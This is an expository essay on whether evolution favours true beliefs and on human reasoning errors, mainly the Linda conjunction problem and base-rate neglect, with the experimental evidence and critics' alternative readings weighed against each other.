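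McKay and Dennett rejected most of the candidates for false beliefs that natural selection favors. Delusions may comfort people, but that doesn't show that they help people leave more surviving descendants. Religious belief may have encouraged cooperation, but the evidence did not show that belief itself was responsible. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for this, and in a preliminary study of McKay's, people who deceived themselves more were, if anything, less likely to win a partner's trust.

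The only candidates for adaptive false beliefs that McKay and Dennett accept are "positive illusions", which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or one's family. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner for qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, most parents thought that their children had more good qualities than the average child, and these parents tended to be more satisfied as parents. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs help couples stay together and look after their children.

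They also cite a study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the late 1980s, when life expectancy was short. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than men who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, reported health, number of symptoms and time since diagnosis. The result is suggestive, but the men who accepted that they were dying may have noticed signs of decline that these measures missed.

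According to a commentary printed with the article, such beliefs may not help in the evolutionary sense even if they prolong life. A dying animal that goes on using its family's food may leave fewer copies of its genes than one that dies early, and the same may once have been true of terminally ill people. The commentary also raises the question of why people would need false beliefs to motivate them when selection could have given them stronger motives. One possible answer is that the obstacles to good design prevented this, but that is hard to test. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett take a position between commentators who saw no convincing evidence of useful false beliefs and those who thought the evidence obvious.

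If positive illusions are adaptations, selection has produced one of the biases psychologists report, since people who overrate themselves are overconfident. The argument from natural selection would then be wrong about these beliefs, even for the conditions in which people evolved. However, McKay and Dennett think such cases are rare and true beliefs are usually more useful.

### Does fitness beat truth?

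The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues reached a much more sweeping conclusion about perception. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that how much something benefits an animal depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. In their simulations, perceptual systems tuned only to fitness routinely outcompeted systems tuned to truth. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Hoffman's group later presented a theorem that a strategy of simply maximising expected fitness does consistently better than one of estimating the true state of the world. Hoffman concludes that what we perceive is like the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide the machine's workings.

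A small example shows how perceptions that track fitness can serve an animal better than perceptions that track the truth. Suppose an animal must choose between two pools, each equally likely to hold any of four amounts of water, from 1 (the least) to 4 (the most). Amounts 2 and 3 are worth 10 units to the animal, while 1 is too little and 4 is dangerous, so both are worth nothing. The animal can have only two different perceptions. If one stands for "1 or 2" and the other for "3 or 4", the animal learns roughly how much water a pool holds, but the average value is 5 in either case, so it might as well choose at random. If one perception instead stands for "2 or 3" and the other for "1 or 4", the animal can pick a good pool whenever there is one. It then gets nothing only when both pools are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5.

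This is the poison calculation in another form. An animal that treats the most likely state of the world as certain will eat a food with a 5% risk. It loses to an animal that also considers how harmful each mistake would be. But an animal that kept the accurate probabilities and weighed them by that harm would make exactly the same choices as one that maximised expected fitness. So the theorem is an argument against acting on a single best guess, not against having accurate information.

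Critics mainly object that animals use the same perceptions for many tasks. The animal that can see only "2 or 3" and "1 or 4" knows when the amount of water is wrong, but it can't tell whether to look for more water or less. Barton Anderson raised this problem in 2015. In 2022 Berke and colleagues simulated creatures that had to use one fixed perceptual system for several tasks, and the fittest were those that perceived the world accurately.

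Dalla Riva's recent preprint *Between Interface and Truth* explains this result mathematically. If an animal cannot change its perceptual system from task to task, the best system distinguishes two states of the world whenever the difference matters for some task the animal regularly faces. States that never need different treatment can look the same without putting the animal at a disadvantage. In the example, an animal that must both choose pools and correct the water level needs three perceptions, one for level 1, one for levels 2 and 3, and one for level 4. It needs to distinguish 2 from 3 only if another task requires it. As the tasks become more varied, the animal may need more distinctions but never fewer. Hoffman's theorem describes the special case of a single task.

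Hoffman and Singh had considered this possibility in 2012 and guessed that more tasks would not make perception more truthful, but they left the question open until someone worked out detailed models. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) asks whether the structures we perceive, such as orderings, also exist in the world. By Dalla Riva's account, it proves that the payoffs for a single task almost never preserve such structures when there are many possible states. For instance, if we assigned ten different payoffs at random to ten amounts of water, the chance that the payoff would rise steadily with the amount is 1 in 3,628,800. But real payoffs are not random, since similar amounts of water are usually worth about the same.

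Dalla Riva's result also has limits. It assumes that perception stays fixed across tasks, and an animal with too few possible perceptions still has to perceive some states of the world as the same even when the difference matters. The result guarantees only the distinctions that an animal's way of life requires, which is much less than a complete picture of the world. It also covers only perception, and an animal that sees accurately can still draw bad inferences from what it sees.

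### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used doubts about selection to argue against naturalism, by which he means the view that there is no God or anything like God. Van Eyghen and Bennett credit his "evolutionary argument against naturalism" with helping to revive the debate over whether selection favours true beliefs. Plantinga argues that selection affects beliefs only through behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce useful behaviour when they are combined with the right desires. A man who wants a tiger to eat him, but thinks the best way to get eaten is to run away, will survive as well as a man who is afraid. Plantinga concludes that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the chance that our minds are reliable is low or unknown, so anyone who accepts both has a reason to distrust all of his beliefs, including those two.

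One reply is that people inherit ways of forming beliefs, not individual beliefs about tigers. To survive snakes, cliffs and rotten meat as well, the man who wants to be eaten would need a separate lucky combination of false belief and strange desire for each. Someone with ordinary desires who forms mostly true beliefs about their surroundings can deal with all of these dangers without such luck. This is a good reason to trust our beliefs about tigers and cliffs, but a weaker reason to trust our beliefs about God or naturalism, which mattered much less directly to our ancestors' survival.

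### What selection does support

Nanay takes a similar position about representation in general. He thinks that selection favours correctness in only some representations, particularly those that directly guide what an animal does. Someone reaching for a branch will miss it if he misjudges its position in either direction. Even here, accuracy can give way to other benefits. The same commenter on Leiter Reports mentions work by the philosopher Adrienne Prettyman on regular inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help us tell things apart.

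So evolution gives us a reason to expect people to be mostly right about matters that came up often in the past and affected many decisions, and where errors in either direction were harmful. If an experiment seemed to show that most people cannot tell which of two nearby branches is closer, the experimenter should suspect faulty equipment. Few problems in the literature on reasoning are like this. Our ancestors' survival did not depend on turning over the right card in Wason's task or accounting for regression to the mean. People also learn much of how they reason from others, and a bad habit can spread through a culture quickly even if it would have been a disadvantage over thousands of generations.

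Psychologists can still use evolutionary theory to decide what to test. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet 2012) reports that evolutionary psychologists predict people will reason much better when information comes in forms that were common in early human environments, such as counts of cases. An experiment could show that this prediction is wrong. Whether selection made people good at a particular kind of reasoning is also an empirical question. If psychologists find that people regularly do it badly, that is some evidence that selection did not make them good at it.

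## The Linda problem: what participants took the question to mean

Critics of the experiments often say that participants misunderstood the question. The Linda problem is a good test of this defence, because critics have proposed several specific misreadings and experimenters have checked for most of them.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the simplest version, 142 undergraduates read this and ticked the more probable of two statements:

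- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five percent of them chose the second statement. If the words mean what they seem to mean, this is a mistake. Let T stand for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Then P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F), and since no probability is negative, P(T and F) cannot be greater than P(T). This is the conjunction rule, and psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone breaks the rule in a direct comparison. The proof holds however strongly the description of Linda suggests that she is a feminist.

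### Attempts to help people see the rule

Tversky and Kahneman began with a less obvious test, in which participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability. They expected people to notice that one of the statements contained another. But 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, and so did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. A different group ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and the two sets of average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the experimenters described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", hardly anyone made the mistake. They concluded that people were judging probability by resemblance, which they call the representativeness heuristic.

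Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the conjunction rule. The table shows how many participants still preferred the feminist bank teller.

| Version | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate how likely each statement is, from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
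| Same ratings, but "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate how likely each statement is, from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

A bet that Linda is a bank teller wins whenever a bet that she is a feminist bank teller wins, so nobody who wants the $10 has a reason to choose the second bet. More than half of the students chose it anyway. In another version, the experimenters gave 58 students an argument for each answer and asked which was more convincing. One argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65% of the students chose the argument from resemblance.

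### Three charitable readings

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objects that Kahneman and Tversky apply the conjunction rule without asking what the words mean in this setting. On their view, he says, one need not even read the description of Linda. He thinks a sensible person uses the description to work out what the question is asking, and that doing so is intelligent rather than fallacious. He also objects more broadly to their choice of norm, denying that the laws of probability apply to every statement about a single event.

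The *Oxford English Dictionary* includes "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth" among the meanings of "probable", and "feminist bank teller" is the more plausible description of Linda given her student years. "Bank teller" may also suggest "bank teller and not a feminist", because the other option mentions feminism. Similarly, if a waiter offers tea or tea with milk, we assume the plain tea comes without milk. Some people may also read "and" as a conditional, so that the longer statement means "If Linda is a bank teller, then she is active in the feminist movement".

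To see what the last two readings predict, suppose that 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and that 4 of those 5 are feminists.

| Reading | Chance of "bank teller" | Chance of "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| As the experimenters intended | 5% | 4% |
| "Bank teller" implies "not a feminist" | 1% | 4% |
| "And" read as a conditional | 5% | 80% |

Drawing on several studies, Gigerenzer estimates that about 20 to 50% of participants infer that "bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist, and that about 10 to 20% read "and" as a conditional. On either reading, the popular answer, "feminist bank teller", is correct. Gigerenzer writes that these inferences can lead people to choose the plain bank teller, but this must be a slip, since both favour the feminist one.

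Tversky and Kahneman had considered the "not a feminist" reading and designed two versions of the question to test it. In one, participants rated each statement separately, which gave them less reason to assume that the statements excluded each other than people may have when choosing between them. Even so, 82% broke the rule. The other version included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which should rule the reading out completely, and the error rate fell to 57%. The reading therefore seems to account for some of the answers, but not most of them.

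The suggestion that people take "probable" to mean "plausible" is harder to test because it is so close to Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation. They think people understand that the question is about probability but answer it by judging resemblance, while their critics think people take the question itself to be about something like resemblance. Both explanations predict the same choice, so Tversky and Kahneman propose to separate them by what people say afterwards. Someone who misunderstood will say that he knew the rule all along and that the question was badly put, whereas someone who committed a fallacy will agree that he made a real error and would probably have made it again. In interviews, most of the statistically untrained participants did not try to defend their answers. But one of them accepted the rule and added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion," which fits either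 explanation.

### The same mistake without the ambiguous words

Problems in which the suspect words are missing or have a clear meaning are more useful. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising physicians problems such as one about a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. The physicians ranked possible symptoms by the probability that each would be "among the conditions experienced by the patient". Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, and shortness of breath is typical. Across five problems like this, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone.

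The instructions reminded the physicians that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. At the end, the experimenters asked how they had interpreted "symptom X", and 60 of the 62 who answered said they took it to mean one of the patient's symptoms, not her only one. So few of the errors can be explained by physicians reading "symptom X" as "only symptom X", the equivalent of reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". When the experimenters showed another 24 physicians that they had broken the rule, most seemed surprised and dismayed, which is not how people usually react to a badly worded question.

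A problem about tennis tested how people read "and". In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked how likely various results were if he reached the next year's final. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". Another 56 people saw sequences of sets won and lost, and marked which ones fitted each statement. Nearly all of them counted a match as fitting the longer statement only if both parts were true. They applied the shorter statement to matches in which Borg lost the first set, whether he went on to win or lose, so they did not take it to mean that he would also lose the match. These were different people doing a different task, and checking sequences one at a time may encourage a literal reading, but nothing in their answers suggests that the wording was confusing.

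The dice problem contains neither "probable" nor "and". Participants imagined or watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. The two serious options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so it can never turn up without the shorter one. The chance of getting RGRRR on any given five rolls is 2/243 (about 0.8%), and the chance of getting GRGRRR on any given six is 4/729 (about 0.5%). But the longer sequence has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who did not.

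These students understood that they were choosing a bet, and no alternative reading of the wording makes GRGRRR the better bet. Most of them apparently failed to notice that it contained the shorter sequence. When the experimenters gave a new group an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument, the one for the shorter sequence. The same sort of help had failed in the Linda problem.

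### Asking for counts

People do much better on some of these problems when they estimate the number of cases rather than a percentage. Tversky and Kahneman reported this in the same paper, using an imaginary health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the students mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second group. Another 117 students read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many of the 100 belonged to each group, and 25% of them made the same mistake. The error rate fell to 11% among 360 students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combined group.

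Gigerenzer cites studies of the Linda problem in which asking for counts also reduced the share of participants who made the error, from about 85% to 20% or less. He complains that Tversky and Kahneman hardly discussed this finding, and he thinks the important task is to explain when and why such errors disappear, not to count how often they do.

Counts may reduce the error by clearing up a misunderstanding, since "probable" has several meanings and "how many" has only one. Kahneman and Tversky argue instead that people who picture 100 individuals can easily see that one group lies inside the other. The health survey results fit their explanation better. The survey's first version asked for percentages and did not use the word "probable", so there was no such misunderstanding for counts to remove. Among students who gave percentages, asking first about men over 55 also cut the error rate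 from 65% to 31%, without changing the meaning of the other questions.

A few of the students who made the mistake when giving percentages may have taken the combined question to mean "Of the men over 55, what percentage have had a heart attack?", but this misreading does not explain their answers as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman put that question to another group, whose average answer was 59%, while the students who had made the mistake gave an average of 45% for the combined question. According to Gigerenzer, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler found that counts also remove most of the errors in the dice problem, which had no ambiguous word to clear up.

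So counts probably help in part by making the rule easier to see. This is good news about people's competence, because someone who answers correctly when thinking of 100 men must be able to grasp that a part cannot be larger than the whole. But it does not mean that the answers people gave without this help were correct.

### When each person sees only one statement

Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in 1996 with an experiment that asked all participants for counts of women who fitted Linda's description. One group of 36 estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and 64% of them obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups, of 33 and 31, each estimated only one of these numbers, along with the number of high school teachers. Their median answers were "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Asking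 for counts had not stopped people from relying on resemblance when nothing alerted them to the rule.

Gigerenzer replied that this does not show that anyone was inconsistent. The conjunction fallacy was supposed to be a conflict between one person's judgments, and nobody in the separate groups had made both judgments. Someone who says "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers may well believe that there are even more bank tellers.

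Kahneman and Tversky think separate groups are the better test of a heuristic, because seeing both options gives people a clue. They had pointed out in 1983 that people seldom get this clue in everyday life, since a doctor or a judge usually considers one possibility at a time. They are right that the groups are informative. If the experimenter assigns people at random, the two groups should be much alike, so many of those who said "more than 50" would presumably have given a low number for bank tellers if they had been in the other group. Each debriefed student in the firefighter study similarly held a belief that depended on which version he had read. But Gigerenzer is right that this is a different failing. A person whose estimates depend on which question comes first has unreliable estimates, but he may still correct them as soon as he sees both questions.

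The two groups may also differ because one of the questions contains extra information. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group judged a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and gave a geometric mean of 0.14%. The other judged a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and gave a geometric mean of 0.47%. Nobody in the first group could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", since their question didn't mention an invasion. However, the longer question may have reminded people of a way in which relations could break down. If so, the forecasters in the first group failed to think of it without being prompted, which is a serious fault in a forecaster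 but doesn't show that they believed two events together were more likely than one of them alone.

### A joint experiment

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, found that the word "and" was also ambiguous in the 1996 experiment. "We invited friends and colleagues" means that we invited everyone who was either a friend or a colleague. If some participants read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way, they were right to give a large number. In 1997 Hertwig repeated the test in Munich with groups of 30. On average, participants estimated that out of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers *who are* active in the feminist movement". Of those who saw the plain "and", 30% asked the experimenter which meaning he intended.

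Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers collecting the data and acting as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments. Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted it had misled his participants. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can hardly mean "bank tellers or feminists". He predicted that the effect would disappear with this phrase, and Kahneman predicted it would remain.

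Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the groups in the table. In the first experiment, they also estimated how many were high school teachers. The second had no extra question, and in the third they ranked and estimated five other groups as well. The last column comes from *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), an online repeat of the test with 1,032 people and no extra questions.

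| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra group | No extra group | Five extra groups | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| "Bank tellers who are feminists" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not asked | not asked |

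In the first experiment the effect appeared, as Kahneman had predicted. It appeared even with "who are", although both men had expected that wording not to produce it. Hertwig suggested dropping the extra question, and in the second experiment the effect appeared only with the plain "and", as he had predicted. Kahneman suspected that people analyse a phrase more carefully when it stands alone, and that comparing it with other groups leads them to judge by resemblance again. When five other groups were included, the effect returned for both phrases. Mellers and colleagues report that the two sides still disagreed after the experiments.

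The result that best supported Hertwig did not replicate in the larger test. Chandrashekar and colleagues left out the extra questions, as Hertwig had proposed, but "and are" still raised the estimate as much as "and" did, by about half a standard deviation.

Their figures also allow another check of Hertwig's explanation. Anyone who counted all women who were either bank tellers or feminists should have answered at least about 58. Roughly one participant in five would have had to read the phrase this way to lift the average from 9.9 to 18.8. That is believable for "and", but much less so for "and are". The same participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. On average, they estimated that 36.2 of 100 people like him were artists and 18.4 were Republicans. If a fifth of them took "Republicans and artists" to mean "either", the average for that phrase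 should also have been above 18.4 unless the others gave very low numbers, but it was 15.2.

James is a problem for Kahneman too, since resemblance should have produced an effect in the James example. In the 2001 experiments, the effect appeared in the second and third rounds but not in the first, possibly because a Republican artist seems an odd combination. Tversky and Kahneman had reported in 1983 that errors become much rarer when the two parts of a conjunction clash, as in "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby". But nobody predicted the failure with James, and it shows that the effect depends a good deal on the example.

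### Were people answering a better question?

Other writers accept that people understood the words but suggest that their answers reflect something more useful than probability. Vincenzo Crupi, Katya Tentori and their colleagues think it is evidential support, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose that 5% of all women are bank tellers and 0.5% are feminist bank tellers, but that among women like Linda the figures are 4% and 3%. Learning about Linda then makes it slightly less likely that she is a bank teller and six times as likely that she is a feminist bank teller. The description therefore supports "feminist bank teller", even though that is still less probable than "bank teller".

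This account makes a prediction that does not follow from the likelihood of the added details alone. In one of Tentori and Crupi's problems, a person has a degree in violin performance, and participants judge whether the person is a mountaineer, a mountaineer who gives music lessons, or a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is more probable than giving music lessons, but a violin degree is no evidence for it. Participants broke the conjunction rule mainly for the music lessons. However, someone who explains the error by resemblance would also expect this, since giving lessons fits a violinist and owning an umbrella does not.

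Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern suggest that people treat the question as a request for a good guess, one that balances the chance of being right against how informative it is. Tversky and Kahneman had considered a similar idea. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9% may be more valuable than one of between 3 and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. If a friend asked what Linda was up to these days, "She's a feminist bank teller" would likewise be a more interesting answer than "She's a bank teller." But Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this explained the fallacy. They thought people asked to rank statements by probability were unlikely to rank them by interest. The idea also does not apply to estimates of percentages, or to bets, where a more informative choice wins nothing extra.

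These accounts may well be right about what goes on in people's minds. Judging support and making informative guesses are useful abilities, and it is no surprise if people use them when asked about probability. But if they understood that the question was about probability, they still gave the wrong answer.

### How much misreading can explain

Gigerenzer gives figures for two inferences that participants may draw. If no participant draws both, then between 30 and 70% of participants read the Linda problem in a way that makes the popular answer correct. Since 85% give that answer, misreading would account for between a third and four fifths of the apparent errors.

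The 1983 experiments allow a rough estimate of how many errors came from misreading the question. Adding "whether or not" lowered the error rate by 25 percentage points, and replacing the question about probability with a bet lowered it by 29. Misreading accounts for about a third of the errors if the two changes helped the same people, and nearly two thirds if they helped entirely different people. The higher figure is probably too high, because both changes also draw attention to the cases in which Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, which makes the rule easier to notice. The graduate students' results are another reason for caution. Only 36% of them broke the rule, and although a statistics course may change what someone takes "probable" to mean, it should not affect whether "bank teller" suggests "not a feminist".

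Misreading explains very little of the results for the physicians' symptoms and the bets on dice. Even in the Linda problem, about 30% of undergraduates understood the question and still chose the less probable answer, based on the 1983 figure most favorable to the misreading explanation.

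## Base rates: which calculation is right and how the question is put

The norm in the Linda problem is so simple that most people accept it once they see it. Problems about base rates require a longer calculation, and critics have disputed the numbers that go into it. A base rate is how common something is in a population. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky reported that people give base rates far too little weight once they have evidence about the individual case, even if that evidence is worthless.

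The norm here is Bayes' rule, a theorem for working out how probable a hypothesis is after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 3 in favour of a hypothesis are the same as a probability of 25%. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. The odds before the evidence, or prior odds, usually come from the base rate.

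### Engineers, cabs and a medical test

Kahneman and Tversky told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. Half the participants read that the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other half read the reverse. Everyone then read five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, who was careful and conservative, had no interest in politics, and enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

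Nobody knows how much better this description fits engineers than lawyers, but both groups read the same description, so the likelihood ratio should be the same for both. Only the prior odds differ. They are 30/70 in one group and 70/30 in the other, a factor of about 5.4, and the final odds should differ by the same factor. If Jack's description fits engineers four times as often as lawyers, for example, the two groups should answer 63% and 90%. Samuels, Stich and Bishop report in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that reversing the numbers had almost no effect on the answers.

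Another description, of a well-liked and able man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession. The right answer was therefore 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about someone they did not describe at all, participants correctly gave 30% or 70%. So they understood what the base rate meant, but stopped using it when they had a description.

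In the taxicab problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court has found that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. People typically say there is an 80% chance that the cab was blue.

In the medical problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. In 1978, Ward Casscells and his colleagues asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease, if we know nothing about the person's symptoms. Only 18% gave an answer close to the correct one, while 45% said 95%.

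| | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cab was blue | 15 to 85 | 80/20 = 4 | 60 to 85 | 41% |
| The person has the disease | 1 to 999 | 100/5 = 20 | 20 to 999 | 2% |

The medical calculation assumes that the test detects everyone who has the disease, which the original problem did not state. If the test missed some cases, the correct answer would be lower than 2%.

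### Cohen's objection to the prior

Cohen held that ordinary people's competence cannot fall short of the norms, so he had to explain why so many people disagree with the textbook answer about the cab. He argued in 1981 that the textbook answer relies on the wrong prior. In his view, the share of blue cabs in the city is only a count of vehicles, but the court is asking about one particular accident, and the answer depends on facts such as which cabs were nearby and how their drivers behaved. Cohen thought that if we have no reason to believe either company's cabs were more prone to this accident, we should treat the two colours as equally likely and accept the witness's 80%.

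Cohen defended this with a medical example. A patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that gives the right result for 80% of patients with each disease indicates B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Cohen nevertheless thought the patient should take the treatment for B, because the patient is concerned with his own case and not with what happens to patients in the long run.

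This is bad advice if the patient knows nothing else that distinguishes him from the others. Among 100 such patients, 95 have A and 5 have B. If all of them follow the test, 80 get the right treatment, but if all of them take the treatment for A, 95 do. Cohen would be right if the patient knew something beyond the base rate, namely that the reasons why A is common did not apply to him. For instance, A might mainly affect old people, and he might be young.

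The same reply applies to the cab problem, though less decisively. The 41% answer depends on assuming that any one blue cab was as likely as any one green cab to have had this accident, which the problem does not state. But the 80% answer depends on a much stranger assumption. It is correct only if the prior odds are even, and because there are so few blue cabs, each would have to be almost six times as likely as each green cab to have such an accident. Someone who knows nothing about the companies has no reason to believe that.

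Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which the companies were the same size but green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The calculation is the same, but people gave the base rate much more weight. This gives Cohen some support, because participants apparently distinguished, as he did, between how many cabs a company has and how prone those cabs are to accidents. It also shows that people do not always ignore base rates, and are more willing to use one when they can see how it might have helped to cause the event.

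### Birnbaum's objection to the witness

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a different problem in 1983, about the likelihood ratio. He applied signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from unclear impressions. At night, some green cabs look rather blue, so a witness needs a threshold for how blue a cab has to look before he calls it blue. If he raises the threshold, he will mistake fewer green cabs for blue ones but miss more blue cabs. A witness who knows that blue cabs are rare, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, will set a high threshold.

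Suppose the court tested the witness with equal numbers of blue and green cabs, and he got 80% of each right. Suppose also that his impressions of each colour follow a bell curve, with the same spread for both. On the street, where only 15% of cabs are blue, if he set his threshold to make the fewest mistakes, he would call about 43% of blue cabs and 3% of green cabs blue. Out of 1,000 cabs, he would call about 64 blue ones and 26 green ones blue, so he would be right about 71% of the time when he said "blue". The popular answer of 80% is closer to this than the textbook's 41%.

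Gigerenzer praises Birnbaum for beginning with what a witness does, as a practising statistician might. He complains that Tversky and Kahneman assumed a single correct answer and got it by putting numbers into a formula.

A defender of the 41% can reply that in Tversky and Kahneman's wording, the court tested the witness under the same circumstances as on the night of the accident. If those circumstances included his threshold, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the textbook answer is right. An answer of 80% is also poor evidence that a participant was thinking about thresholds, since someone who just repeated the witness's reliability would give it too. Birnbaum himself found that some people answered 12%, apparently by multiplying 15% by 80%, and neither objection makes that answer reasonable.

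The objections show that the cab problem leaves out some information the calculation needs, and that a thoughtful person could reach a figure well above 41%, but they do not show that most participants reasoned this way.

The arguments against using the base rate as the prior fail for the engineers and lawyers problem, because the instructions said that the descriptions came at random from a set of 100. The right prior probability that each person described was an engineer was therefore 30% or 70%, depending on the version. A suspicious participant might have doubted the random draw, with good reason, because the experimenters had written the descriptions to fit stereotypes. But it is not clear why he would reject that part of the instructions for Dick and not for the person without a description.

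Cohen's objection has a little force in the medical problem. Doctors usually test people who have some sign of illness, and the disease is more common than 1 in 1,000 among them. But respondents had to assume that they knew nothing about symptoms. And 95% would be correct only if about half of the people tested had the disease, which is hard to reconcile with a disease this rare.

A better excuse is that some people misread the question. "A false positive rate of 5%" means that 5% of healthy people test positive. Someone who took it to mean that 5% of positive results are false would be right to answer 95%. This may explain some of the answers, although it would be an alarming mistake for people at a medical school to make.

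### The medical problem in counts

The problem becomes much easier if we imagine 1,000 people. One of them has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 who are healthy, about 50 also test positive. So about 51 people test positive, and 1 of those 51, or about 2%, is ill.

Counts like these are natural frequencies. They come from following a single group of people and dividing it into smaller groups, so they already include the base rate. Once we know that 1 ill person and 50 healthy people test positive, we no longer need to know that there were 1,000 people to begin with. Counts from two separate groups of equal size leave the base rate out. Suppose someone reads that 1,000 out of 1,000 ill people test positive, and so do 50 out of 1,000 healthy people. The figures are correct, but if he compares 1,000 with 50, he will conclude that a positive result is right about 95% of the time, which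 is the common wrong answer.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the Harvard problem in counts and asked how many of the people who test positive have the disease. In the version that Samuels and colleagues quote, 76% of participants gave the correct answer, compared with 18% at Harvard. But Cosmides and Tooby also explained what a false positive is, stated that the test detects every case, and said that a lottery had chosen the 1,000 people. These changes remove the possible misreading and address the objection that people who take a test are usually ill already, so they may account for some of the improvement.

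Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage made a fairer comparison in 1995 by giving people a range of problems in both forms. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, participants solved 48% of the problems when they were stated in frequencies and 22% when they were stated in probabilities.

Later results are less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, presented an early analysis of 90 effects from 30 papers. Natural frequencies clearly helped, but many people still failed. In their full 2017 meta-analysis, the average success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, still use these figures as the best estimate.

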